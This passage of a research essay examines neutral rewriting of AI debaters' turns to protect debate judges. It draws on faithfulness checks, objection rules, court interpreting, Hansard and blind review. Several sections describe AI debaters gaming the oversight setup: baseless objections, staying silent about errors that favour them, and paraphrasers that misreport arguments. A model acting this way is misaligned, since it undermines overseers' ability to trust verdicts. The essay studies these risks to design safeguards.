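*PeerReveal* (2026) offers a more realistic starting point. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare 1,810 AI-rewritten peer reviews with the human originals, and Claude judged 91.2% of the rewrites faithful. The rewrites kept the original's stance in 99.4% of the pairs, and the unfaithful ones mostly dropped a detail, such as a citation. Peer reviews are arguments, so this is fairly close to debate, though Claude may have misjudged some of the 8.8% it marked unfaithful. Two of the single models in Hobbs and Hinson's tests each accepted about 89% of supported claims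 and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. The third row of the table combines the figures from both sources, treating the rates for single claims as if they applied to whole turns.

| Check | Distorted turns in 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 60 | 54 | 47 | 53% | 6 |
| The same check with a better paraphraser | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
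| Catches 67%, wrongly flags 11% | 88 | 59 | 100 | 37% | 29 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%, with a second check of flagged turns | 60 | 49 | 2 | 95% | 11 |

A better paraphraser makes each flag less likely to be correct, because there are fewer real errors to find. A second check removes most false alarms but nearly doubles missed errors. The last row is accurate only if the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they use similar models.

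Requiring every claim to pass can reject most faithful rewrites. A turn with 12 claims in each version needs 24 tests. If each test wrongly rejects a sound claim 11% of the time, independently, a faithful turn has only a 6% chance of passing (0.89<sup>24</sup>). Requiring two models to agree before rejecting a claim would raise this to about 75%, but would cut the share of bad claims caught from 67% to 45%. With checkers this weak, the system should use flags to choose which turns to recheck, not to reject turns automatically.

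A paraphraser may also distort one side's arguments more often than the other's. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet reported what a source claimed only 66.7% of the time when the claim conflicted with its own view, 32.3 percentage points less often than when the two agreed. If a paraphraser distorted 10% of one debater's turns and 2% of the other's, the average would still be 6%, but a check that catches 90% of distortions would miss five times as many for the first debater as for the second. Developers should count flags separately for each side, as well as running the matched-pair test for tilt.

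### Letting debaters object

A debater knows its own argument better than a weak checker does, so it makes sense to let it object when a restyled turn misstates that argument. The procedure could work like this:

1. The debater sees its original turn and the restyled turn side by side, before the judge sees anything.
2. It names one misstated claim and quotes the words from both versions.
3. It proposes the smallest correction that would fix the claim.
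4. An arbiter, which can be a person or a trusted model but not the judge, compares the two passages and rules.
5. If the arbiter upholds the objection, the correction goes through the style check and the entailment check, and the judge reads only the corrected turn.

In the flawed restyling above, Debater A could quote "unless dropout differed between arms" from its original argument and ask for the clause to be restored. The arbiter must rule on what Debater A wrote, not on what it says it meant. Otherwise a debater who noticed a gap in its argument after reading the plain version could fill it by claiming that the paraphraser had left something out.

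If a debater objects that a rewrite misrepresents its argument, the judge shouldn't see the objection, because debaters could use such objections to win sympathy.

Debaters could use corrections to restore rhetoric that the paraphraser removed. For example, Debater A might say that "rules out" is too weak and propose "decisively rules out". It is safer if the arbiter decides only whether there is an error and the paraphraser writes the correction, changing only the disputed words. The debater's proposal then serves to explain the problem.

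Silence is harder to deal with, because a debater has no reason to report an error that makes its case look stronger. Many errors will be of this kind, since models raise certainty more often than they lower it. Letting the opponent object as well largely solves this. Only one debater can win, so an error that changes the odds must give one of them a reason to object. But both may stay silent if each thinks the error helps its own case, and the verdict could then depend on a claim that neither made. For example, if the rewrite strengthens Debater A's claim to "rules out", A may expect the stronger wording to persuade the judge, while B expects to refute it by pointing to a remote possibility.

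Letting the opponent object also has a drawback, because Debater B could object to every strong sentence in Debater A's turn in the hope of weakening some of them. A reasonable limit is to let Debater B object only that the restyled turn adds to or overstates the original, and to leave complaints about lost content to Debater A.

### Discouraging baseless objections

Suppose a baseless objection has a probability *p* of succeeding, success raises the debater's chance of winning by *g*, and the debater pays a penalty *c* if the arbiter rejects it. With a win worth 1, the objection pays if:

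*pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If *p* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.05, any penalty above about 0.006 makes a baseless objection not worth raising. A genuine objection with the same gain and an 80% chance of success remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches 0.2, so a wide range of penalties deters only the baseless one. But if the arbiter can't follow the argument, and genuine and baseless objections both succeed half the time, any penalty that deters one also deters the other. Objections are therefore least reliable when the argument is hard to follow, which is also when the paraphraser is most likely to need correcting.

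| Rule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One objection per turn | Simple, and it limits the delay | A badly garbled turn may contain several errors. |
| A penalty for each rejected objection | Debaters can object as often as they have good grounds | It only affects debaters in training, and it also discourages genuine objections that are hard to prove. |
| A fixed budget for the whole debate | Debaters save objections for errors that matter | Any objections left in the last round cost nothing to use. |

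A fixed limit on objections would be unfair to careful debaters if every objection counted, because the paraphraser has more to get wrong in arguments with many conditions. The system should count only rejected objections. A limit of two rejected objections per debate, plus a small penalty for each during training, seems a sensible starting point. The penalty discourages debaters from using up the rest of their limit in the last round.

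### Back-reconstruction, human audits and planted errors

In back-reconstruction, a fresh model given only the restyled turn writes out the argument. The checker compares this reconstruction with the original, which can catch ambiguities that an entailment check misses. For example, if the restyled turn doesn't attribute the 12% figure to Debater B, the model may present it as a result of Debater A's own trial.

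However, the fresh model may cause many of the mismatches itself, because it can change the argument's meaning while reconstructing it. Developers can have it reconstruct the argument from the original turn too, and count only the errors that appear with the restyled version alone. A model with knowledge of the subject may also fill in a condition that the restyled version left out, which would hide the omission.

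People should read a sample of the turns, though this is slow. Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per example, and pairs of them initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. Models had flagged these examples as doubtful, so a random sample should be easier. Random audits of turns that passed the check will find few errors. With the illustrative figures, 6 of the 899 passed turns are distorted, and a sample of 100 would contain none of them about half the time. Finding no errors in 300 turns would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This would take 40 hours of work if two people read each turn for four minutes.

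Developers can learn more for the same effort by planting errors. They take restyled turns that people have confirmed are faithful, introduce one known distortion into each, and count how many the check catches. They should work on copies of finished debates so that no planted error reaches a real verdict. They should also include faithful turns with no planted error to measure false alarms.

Researchers should also report the check's detection rate for each kind of error. If there are eight kinds and the check catches 96% of errors in seven of them but only 48% of lost hedges, its average is still 90%. If it catches 45 of 50 planted errors of one kind, its true detection rate for that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so smaller samples aren't much use.

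The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many errors the check missed. If people confirm 54 of the flags on real turns, and the check catches 90% of planted errors, there were probably about 60 distorted turns in all, of which the check missed about 6. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Errors invented for the test are often too obvious, so it is better to copy mistakes that paraphrasers have made.

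Developers can also use planted errors to test the objection procedure. They can show both debaters restyled turns, each with one error that either hurts or helps its author, and compare how often the author and the opponent object.

### What to do when a turn fails

If a rewrite fails the check, the paraphraser can try again, and the retry works better with an explanation of what went wrong. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a checker to explain its verdicts, partly by rewarding explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. An explanation like "the restyled turn drops the condition about dropout" gives the paraphraser something specific to fix.

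Retries also give bad drafts more chances to pass. If the paraphraser distorts a difficult argument every time and the check catches each distorted draft 90% of the time, a distorted draft gets through 10% of the time with one attempt and 19% with two. This is a good reason to keep the limit of two attempts.

Voiding the turn is the worst option, because the debater loses its argument over a mistake it didn't make. Voiding the whole debate is fairer, since neither side gains, but many debates would be lost. If the check flags 10.1% of turns, as in the illustrative example, about 47% of six-turn debates would have at least one flagged turn. One retry would reduce this to about 6% if failures were independent, but they won't be, because some arguments are hard to paraphrase. Discarding those debates would remove many of the hardest questions from training.

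When a passage fails the check, the best fallback seems to be to give only that passage the light clean-up already suggested for turns the paraphraser can't understand. The rest of the turn stays restyled, so a debater gains much less from writing obscurely. If the checker can't identify the failed passage, the whole turn should get the light clean-up, and a person should read it before the verdict counts towards anyone's reward.

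## How courts, parliaments and journals handle neutral rewriting

Court interpreters, parliamentary reporters and copy editors reword what other people say, and journals try to stop an author's reputation from influencing reviewers. These practices have well-developed rules about what a rewriter may change and who can object, but the rules differ on whether the rewriter should keep the speaker's style.

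### Court interpreters keep the style

Court interpreters do the job most like the paraphraser's, because jurors who don't speak the witness's language rely on the interpreter's version. But professional codes require interpreters to preserve the speaker's style, not neutralize it. Indiana Courts tell them not to "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit" any statement, so they must keep the language as crude or as scholarly as the original.

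The *Federal Court Interpreter Orientation Manual and Glossary* (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2024) rules out paraphrasing and condensing because an interpreter who did either would be deciding which parts of the testimony matter. Interpreters must not convert kilos into pounds, and they must reproduce the speaker's mistakes. The sample house style for debate has similar rules against converting figures and correcting errors, but it does not require preserving each speaker's idioms and level of formality, as court interpreters must.

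Oregon Courts explain that court interpreting aims to put people who don't speak English on an equal footing with those who do. Jurors can hear when an English-speaking witness hesitates or chooses simple words, so they should be able to tell when a Spanish-speaking witness does the same. Neutral rewriting also aims for equality, but by hiding both speakers' styles.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that interpreters' choices can affect how credible a witness seems. Berk-Seligson (2002) found in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* that listeners thought better of a Spanish-speaking witness when the interpreter's English included polite forms such as "sir". According to the Administrative Office, her studies found that hedging, formality, grammatical changes and the testimony's length also influenced jurors. The Open University notes that interpreters often add a polite form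 of address that the witness didn't use, and that such choices can affect how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy the witness seems.

Hedging may affect verdicts. *Well…ah…* reports an experiment in which a prosecution witness testified in English or in Spanish with an interpreter, either with or without hedges and hesitations. Jurors who heard the interpreted testimony convicted the defendant 47% of the time if the witness spoke without hesitation and 34% if he hedged and hesitated. The researchers varied the witness's style, not the interpreter's accuracy, but an interpreter who tidied up a hesitant witness's testimony might have a similar effect. The effect depended on which language the jurors mainly spoke, so the 13-point gap may not apply to other juries.

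Hale, Bond and Sutton (2011), in *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, expected a foreign accent in the interpreter to hurt the witness, but listeners rated the accented versions as more credible, honest and persuasive. In *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else*, mock jurors watched a defendant testify either directly in English or through an interpreter, and the interpreter didn't change their perceptions in the way the researchers had predicted. That experiment tested the effect of having an interpreter, not the effect of the interpreter's wording, so it doesn't contradict Berk-Seligson. Both results are reasons not to assume that every change of style moves a verdict, or to guess the direction without testing it.

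In a US federal court, a lawyer, a witness, the defendant or the judge can challenge an interpretation. The interpreter must then respond on the record, either by giving the correct wording or by saying, "The interpreter stands by the interpretation." Under the manual, the record should include the lawyer's question, the witness's answer, the objection and the corrected answer. The interpreter discusses the challenge only with the judge. Interpreters who work in pairs correct each other by whispering or passing a note, and involve the court only if they have to. This resembles having a checker review a restyled turn before the debate judge reads it.

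The comparison with debate fails mainly because witnesses and debaters have different roles. A witness describes what happened, and hesitation may be a sign of a poor memory, so removing it could hide evidence. A debater trained to win will hesitate only if hesitating helps it win, which makes it more like a lawyer. The manual describes how each side in an American trial presents its most persuasive arguments, with nobody rewriting them first. However, a debater in training does something close to practising thousands of times on copies of the same juror, which no lawyer has done, so the trial example may not justify leaving debaters' prose alone. The interpreters' codes are therefore a good reason to preserve a debater's mistakes, gaps and conditions, but a weaker reason to preserve its tone.

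### Hansard removes repetition but keeps the argument

Hansard, the official report of what members of the UK Parliament say, allows more editing. It is a "substantially verbatim" report, with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed, but it must leave out "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument" (Hansard, 1984). The Speaker of the House of Commons read out this rule from Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, after an MP complained in 1984 that the report had left something out.

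A house style for debate could adopt Hansard's wording. A paraphraser told only to preserve the meaning might cut an example because the general claim already covers it, and Hansard's requirement to keep whatever illustrates the argument would prevent this. The rule seems to exist mainly to make speeches readable, but it also reduces some differences between speakers, because the edited speech of someone who repeats and corrects themselves reads more like a fluent speaker's.

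Hansard's reporters don't always preserve as much as the rule suggests. Eagles describes a 1992 article by the linguist Stef Slembrouck, who found that the reporters frequently deleted hedges and expressions of the speaker's attitude, and made statements more explicit. Models make similar changes when they paraphrase. Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests* describes a later comparison of Hansard with recordings of Prime Minister's Questions, which found that Hansard changed vocabulary and grammar and left out most interruptions, such as shouts of dismay. These studies compared texts with speech, so we can't tell from them whether the editing changes readers' opinions.

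MPs can ask Hansard for corrections, and its rules for refusing them are especially useful for debate. Jack Homer, Hansard's editor, gave two examples in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). If an MP says that a constituent will turn 100 tomorrow, when the birthday is actually the day after, Hansard's staff can correct it without telling readers. But if an MP gets a detail slightly wrong in a question and a minister answers the question as asked, the staff refuse to correct it, because the correction would change what the minister was answering.

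The same problem could arise between debaters. Suppose Debater A writes that a trial had 421 participants, Debater B points out that it had 412, and someone then silently corrects A's turn. Debater B seems to be objecting to a mistake that A never made. A debate system should therefore allow silent corrections only until the opponent replies. After that, Debater A can correct itself in its next turn, where the judge can see both the error and the correction.

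Formal corrections in Parliament leave the original text in place. Before 2007, ministers had five ways of correcting themselves in writing, including a letter that left no trace in Hansard. In *Corrections to the Official Report*, the House of Commons Procedure Committee proposed a single corrections page that would show the original passage followed by the correction, under the responsible minister's name. Ministers could not use it to add information or continue the argument, and they had to tell the member whose question had led to the error before publishing the correction. The page carried an average of 1.06 ministerial corrections per sitting day between 2007 and 2022, according to the committee's *Correcting the record* (2023).

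Backbench MPs, who hold no ministerial or similar post, could not at first use Hansard's corrections page. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th April 2024* (2024) records the Speaker's announcement that all members could now submit written corrections of factual errors, with a footnote linking readers to the original. Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026), for example, reprints a passage from a speech given a week earlier and cites the volume and column where it first appeared.

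Members can't use these corrections to change an opinion or clarify what they meant. Mark Spencer, then the minister responsible for government business in the Commons, told the committee that someone who says something stupid shouldn't be able to claim later that they didn't quite mean it. Debaters need the same restriction. For the same reason, whoever rules on an objection should look only at what the debater wrote.

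Even a change from plural to singular can cause a dispute. In a 1988 exchange recorded in Hansard, an MP complained that an opponent had said "there are no such commitments" about Labour's spending plans, then had the report changed to "there is no such commitment". The MP argued that the first version disowned every pledge the party had made since the election, and that the second meant something completely different. The MP didn't blame the reporters, who might not have realised how much the change mattered. A paraphraser that doesn't follow an argument could make the same mistake.

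Reporters can also accept a change they should have refused. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) describes how, in 1966, the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out words that farmers might have taken as an insult. The reporters accepted the edit, but the Speaker and the editor later restored the original words. In 1998, the Speaker looked at words missing from the report of a speech by Tony Blair, decided that their removal hadn't altered his meaning, and took no action. Both decisions depended on someone being able to compare the edited version with the words actually spoken.

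According to Hansard (1959), the House of Lords editor had complete discretion over corrections and accepted changes to the sense of a speech only after verifying them. A member whose correction was refused could make a Personal Statement in the House. Similarly, a debater who loses an objection to a rewrite can explain its position in its next turn, where its opponent can answer.

According to the Scottish Parliament's *Guidance on corrections to the Official Report*, members must send correction requests from their own email address, and staff can't accept requests from third parties. This restriction is common, but it would work badly in AI debate because it would rule out objections from the opponent, which are needed to catch rewriting errors that help the debater who wrote the turn.

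The Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* requires reporters to stay closer to a speaker's exact words when the subject is politically sensitive. Reporters should also generally keep the exact words of committee witnesses, even when these are confusing or ungrammatical. A debate system could likewise rewrite opening turns normally and make fewer changes once the dispute has narrowed to one or two claims, but debaters might then save their rhetoric for the last round.

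MPs hear and reply to the original speech, and Hansard publishes its edited text up to three hours later. A mistake in that text may mislead the public or a later court, but it can't change how MPs voted that afternoon. The judge in an AI debate reads only the restyled turn, so an error can affect the verdict before anyone corrects it.

### What hiding the author's name achieves

Journals and conferences usually hide reviewers' names from authors. In double-blind review they also hide authors' names from reviewers, so that a famous name or university doesn't count in a paper's favour. Because nobody rewrites the paper, blind review can show the effect of a judge knowing less about an author, but not the effect of changing the prose.

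In the best-known controlled comparison, at a 2017 computer science conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin had four people review each paper, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Among reviewers who could see the names, the odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities, and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. Multiplying the odds by 1.63 would raise a 20% chance of a recommendation to about 29%.

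These figures may overstate the effect of prestige. The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores to adjust for the quality of each paper, but such scores are noisy. If famous authors write better papers, some of the difference in quality remains after the adjustment and looks like bias. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh showed in 2019 that this kind of test can indicate bias where there is none, and that the way reviewers chose and received their papers could add to the problem. The reviewers may still have been biased, but the experiment can't establish by how much.

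In 2022, Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. About 23% recommended rejection when they saw only the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only the associate's. Everyone reviewed the same paper, so its quality can't explain these gaps, though a single paper with such a famous author probably produces a larger effect than usual.

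An older experiment found a less regular pattern. Blank (1991) randomly assigned papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Hiding authors' names lowered acceptance rates for those at universities just below the top rank, but made little difference for those at the very top or near the bottom. Reviewers were also more critical when they didn't know who had written a paper. A debate judge that became stricter with both sides wouldn't necessarily become fairer.

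Estimates of how often reviewers correctly guess the author vary widely. In Blank's experiment, blinded reviewers identified the author almost half the time. Le Goues and colleagues studied three software conferences from 2016 and found that between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on the topic guessed more often but were no more accurate. Anonymity may work well in a large field, or the figures may miss reviewers who recognised the work and didn't say so, or who found it online. In a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, more than a third of reviewers at two conferences admitted to searching for a paper they had been assigned.

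Imperfect anonymity can still reduce bias. If knowing the author's name raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points and a quarter of reviewers guess the name correctly, the average advantage falls to 2.5 points, assuming that a correct guess has the same effect as seeing the name. The same calculation could apply to a paraphraser that hides which model wrote an argument from most judges, even though trained classifiers can often identify the model. But one model may judge every debate in a training run, and if it learns to recognise a debater, the advantage won't average out as it would across many independent reviewers.

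### Copy editors ask the author

A copy editor changes an author's prose to fit a publisher's house style on matters such as spelling, punctuation, abbreviations and references. The editor usually makes routine changes without asking, marks larger ones for the author to see, and writes a query when the meaning is unclear. The author then answers the queries and approves the final text. House style is mainly meant to make articles consistent with one another, while a debate paraphraser is meant to give opposing arguments the same chance of persuading the judge.

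There is little good evidence on what copy-editing achieves. Wager and Middleton reviewed studies of editing at biomedical journals for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, and found surprisingly few rigorous ones. They found some evidence that editing as a whole improves papers, but we can't tell from this how often an edit changes the meaning or how many of those changes are caught through editors' queries.

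An author query would settle which of the two possible readings of "noise" Debater A intended, so the paraphraser wouldn't have to guess.

Queries would need tighter rules in a debate, because a debater could use its answer to improve its argument. Before the opponent replies, the paraphraser could offer two readings of an unclear word and let the debater choose one without adding any words. If the debater won't choose, the original word stays. Even this gives the debater some help, because it removes an ambiguity that a careful opponent could have exploited. The paraphraser should therefore send a query only when the house style requires it to replace an unclear word, and otherwise keep the word.

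Giving debaters the final right of approval that journal authors have over edits would be a mistake. Authors and publishers both want a clear article, but a debater may have an incentive to keep the wording that the paraphraser is supposed to remove. It could reject every plain version until the system stopped producing new ones.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy is closer to the purpose of a debate house style because it deals with loaded language. The policy also bars editors from stating facts as mere opinions. A paraphraser breaks this rule when it changes "the trial had 412 participants" to "Debater A believes the trial had 412 participants". According to Wikipedia's guidance for editors, verbs such as "claimed" can make a speaker sound less credible than "said" does.

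Other parts of the policy would damage a debate. Wikipedia articles must represent opinions in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so an editor may add a missing view or shorten a minority one. A paraphraser that did this would be answering the debater instead of restating its case. It would also favour the majority view, when the debate may be meant to find out whether the majority is wrong. And the earlier tests of GPT-4 showed that a model given the policy doesn't necessarily make the same edits as experienced editors.

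The practices differ most clearly when applied to the same words. Suppose someone says, "Well, the trial, the trial almost certainly rules out a benefit above 3 points. My opponent's figure is noise."

| Rewriter | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Court interpreter | Keeps the "well", the repetition and the dismissive tone. |
| Hansard reporter | Drops the "well" and the repeated words. The rule protects "almost certainly", though reporters often delete such hedges. |
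| Copy editor | Tidies the sentence and asks the author what "noise" means. |
| Wikipedia editor | Attributes the disputed claims to the speaker and looks for reliable sources on both sides. |
| Debate paraphraser | Removes the repetition and dismissive tone, keeps the logic, and doesn't look for sources. |

### Rules a debate system could adopt

Debate developers should write down which changes the paraphraser may make without asking, which it must ask about first, and which it may never make. The instruction "Make the turn neutral" is too vague, since an interpreter, a reporter and an encyclopedia editor would each apply it differently. A written list also lets someone reject an edit without deciding whether it makes the turn more neutral.

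The system should permanently keep the original turn, the restyled turn and a log of every correction. Federal courts illustrate the risk of losing the original. When a witness testifies in another language, the record contains only the English interpretation, so without a recording, someone who suspects a mistake months later may have nothing to compare it with. Keeping the original is much easier in a debate because the debater's turn is already text. The log should include silent corrections too, since many small changes in one side's favour could reveal a problem that no single change would.

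Corrections also have to be easy to see. An investigations reporter told the Commons committee that links to ministerial corrections sometimes led to a blank page, and that readers had to know to click through to the next column. People spent an average of one minute reading Hansard online in 2017, so few would have kept looking. Auditors reading thousands of debates will also have little time, and a log that shows both versions side by side would save them from searching for the change.

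Finally, a named person should answer for the rewriting. An interpreter has to defend a disputed phrase in court, a minister's name appears above a correction, and Wikipedia's page histories show which account made each edit. Although a language model can explain its edits, it can't take responsibility for them, so someone at the AI company should approve the house style, decide difficult objections and be able to suspend the paraphraser. That person can't read every turn in a large training run, so they would have to rely on samples and debaters' objections.

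The person who checks the rewriting shouldn't also be responsible for the debaters' win rates, and should rule only on whether a restyled turn matches the original. Tom Goldsmith, a senior Commons official, warned the committee against asking parliamentary staff to decide which of two competing factual claims was true, because this would draw them into the political argument. A checker who corrected debaters' facts would likewise be drawn into the debate, and would be doing the judge's job before the judge had read it.

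## What rewriting does to verdicts

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of neutral rewriting in debate. Such a test would compare judges' verdicts on the same debates with and without a trusted model's rewriting of both sides. Most of the related evidence is about how much style affects judges' verdicts, which puts an upper limit on how much rewriting could help but doesn't show how much it would.

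*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) has the closest design. In it, GPT-4o mini decides what remedy a complaint deserves. Each of 500 complaints comes in 36 versions that imitate different kinds of writers. The model decides on the complaints as written, then again after rewriting them in one plain, neutral style. In a third condition, it rewrites each complaint in three styles, and the researchers average the outcomes. They instruct the model to keep every fact, claim and request, including how strong and certain each one is. The setup is still quite different from debate, because the complaints have no opponent and one model does both the rewriting and the deciding.

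The design also checks that rewriting preserves the differences between strong and weak complaints, and a debate experiment should do the same. The researchers prepare stronger and weaker versions of 200 complaints and measure the gap between the decisions on them. Retention is the gap after rewriting divided by the gap before. A paraphraser that made every complaint sound equally deserving would remove the effect of style, but its retention would be close to zero.

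### How far rhetoric moved human judges

Liu and colleagues provide the best estimate of the problem that rewriting is meant to fix. In debates about four detective stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical device and the other side's turns stayed the same, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side, with a 50-cent bonus for choosing correctly.

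The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The vote differed by twice that, about 17 points, between debates where one side used a device and debates where the other side did.

The shift favours whoever uses the device, whether or not they are right. If only the debater with the false answer uses it, accuracy falls by almost 9 points. If both debaters use it equally well, the effects may cancel, in which case removing it would hardly change accuracy.

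None of the four devices had a significant effect alone, partly because no more than about 80 people saw each one.

| Device | What the debater did | Shift in points (95% interval) | Could a faithful paraphraser remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Told the judge to start from one piece of evidence, then returned to it in the rebuttal | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | Partly. It can tone down the cue, but must keep the point and its place in the argument. |
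| Fallacies | Used one of seven logical errors, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | No. The error is part of the argument. |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | Mostly |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | Hardly at all |

Jargon is the only device that a paraphraser could mostly remove. One example calls a witness's mistake about time a "localized temporal inconsistency", which a paraphraser following a house style could easily put into ordinary English. But the estimated effect of jargon is 7.2 points, and the interval includes zero. So the study is good evidence that rhetorical devices affect verdicts, but weak evidence that neutral rewriting would prevent this effect.

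In the short version of the verbosity example, muddy footprints connect Daniel to the garden. The long version adds a broken latch, which shows someone came through the rear gate, and a witness who saw Daniel nearby. A judge who finds the long version more convincing may be responding sensibly to the extra evidence. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect of any device, so part of the 8.6 points may not be bias.

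Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before any person read them. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six model judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. The screening probably makes the effect larger than it would be for ordinary rhetoric, though a debater trained to win might find stronger devices. In 38 of the 64 manipulated debates, only one model changed its verdict, the minimum needed to pass. In another, jargon in the wrong side's arguments changed the verdicts of all five models that had named the real culprit.

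The 22-point effect of speaking order in this study is less certain than it looks, because Liu and colleagues kept the same order in every version of a story. The figure therefore compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier.

Attention to evidence may also affect verdicts. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Perhaps better judges are just more likely to mention physical evidence. Still, telling judges to look for it would take much less work than rewriting every turn, so an experiment on rewriting should include that alternative.

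### Layout, length and fluency with model judges

Layout has the largest measured effect on model judges. On a sample of 30 pairs with the same content, four of the five models that Soumik tested chose markdown over plain prose between 73% and 97% of the time. A short program can strip the layout from both sides, so researchers who compare heavily formatted originals with plain restyled turns might credit the paraphraser with a gain that the program could have produced alone.

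When one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer one, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Deleting padding could therefore hurt a wordy debater with one judge and help it with another, so testing a paraphraser with a single judge model wouldn't show how well it works in general.

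Soumik also changed the judges' instructions so that they scored each answer against a rubric, reasoned step by step, and compared the answers in both orders. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study measured agreement about chatbot answers rather than the accuracy of debate verdicts, but nobody has measured a comparable gain from rewriting.

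In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou and colleagues had seven models choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most of the models favoured the English answer, despite instructions to ignore language. The study didn't test whether judges prefer polished prose, but it gives us reason to doubt that telling a judge to ignore style will be enough.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the judges simply preferred text they found predictable. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages, the correlation between an answer's perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Differences in predictability therefore explain roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. If debate judges were similar, making both sides' prose equally predictable would remove only a small influence on their choices. But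 translation changes much more than a text's polish, so this result is only weak evidence about debate.

### A case where restyling hardly helped

*RealMath-Eval* tested whether restyling could correct bad judgments and found that it rarely did. A model rewrote 72 student solutions in textbook style, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded by at least two points. Gemini still misgraded 64 of them (88.9%) by at least that much, and its mark matched the expert's exactly in only two cases.

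Some of these errors have nothing to do with style. In one example, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both mistakes but gave the solution 10 marks out of 14, while the expert gave it 5. A neutral paraphrase won't help a judge that notices a flaw but gives it too little weight.

Even the improvement in the other eight solutions may not be due to restyling. The researchers chose solutions that had been graded badly, so some marks would probably have improved if Gemini had graded the same text again. They compared the restyled versions' marks only with the original marks, so they can't separate the two effects. The sample also contained no well-graded solutions, so they couldn't test whether restyling makes good judgments worse.

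Style may matter more in debate than it did here. Gemini had a reference answer and a marking scheme for each solution, while a debate judge often has neither and must choose between two conflicting accounts. The result is evidence that restyling can't fix a judge's reasoning, but weaker evidence that it would have no effect on a debate.

### The missing experiment

A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could generate a set of debates with known answers, store the original turns, and make every other version from those transcripts. They could use Carro and colleagues' debate format, including the instruction to use persuasive rhetoric. Omitting that instruction in half the debates would show whether the paraphraser helps only when debaters are told to be rhetorical, which would make it less useful.

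The experiment should include questions about a source the judge can't see, such as a hidden story, and questions whose answers it can check, such as a program. Researchers should first run the audit that Elasky and colleagues suggest, to confirm that debate helps their chosen judge. If the original debates don't help the judge, the experiment can't show whether rewriting preserves their benefit.

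| What the judge reads | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original turns | The starting point |
| The same turns again, with no memory of the first verdict | How much verdicts change by chance |
| Original turns without layout | How much a simple program can achieve |
| Restyled turns from both sides | The effect of the full proposal |
| Restyled turns from the correct side only | What the correct side gains or loses |
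| Restyled turns from the incorrect side only | What the incorrect side gains or loses |
| Original turns, with instructions to check the evidence and ignore style | Whether better instructions work as well as rewriting |

The repeat judgment matters because verdicts can change even when the evidence doesn't. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of model judges that were more often unanimous after discussing a case. Asking each judge to reconsider carefully, without telling it what the others thought, produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity that a full discussion did. A researcher who saw only the discussion might have thought that the arguments had persuaded everyone.

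Judges in the experiment also shouldn't see one another's verdicts. When the researchers showed judges random verdicts from invented colleagues, the judges changed their minds 458 times, 410 of them towards the majority.

Restyling one side at a time would show which side benefits from rewriting. Suppose judges are right in 75% of the original debates, 82% when only the incorrect side is restyled, and 73% when only the correct side is. Rewriting then lowers the incorrect side's win rate by 7 points and the correct side's by 2, as supporters of rewriting would hope. If the two drops were swapped, the paraphraser would be damaging good arguments more than bad ones. These results would need careful interpretation, because the contrast between a plain debater and a forceful one may itself affect the judge.

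Both people and models should act as judges, and their results should be reported separately. A model can judge every version of a debate in a fresh session, but a person will remember a version they have already read, so each person should judge only one version of each debate.

Using stored transcripts keeps the arguments constant, but the debaters in them answered each other's original words, not the restyled ones they would answer in a real system. If stored transcripts give a promising result, researchers should repeat the experiment with live debates.

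Researchers should then repeat the experiment with trained debaters, which are the ones that matter for oversight. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by having a model debate copies of itself, which would work here too. One group would train with a judge that reads original turns, and another with a judge that reads restyled turns. Researchers would then test judges on debates from both groups, and from untrained debaters, in both original and restyled versions. A paraphraser that adds five points with untrained debaters may add nothing once debaters have learned what the rewriting leaves intact.

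### What to measure

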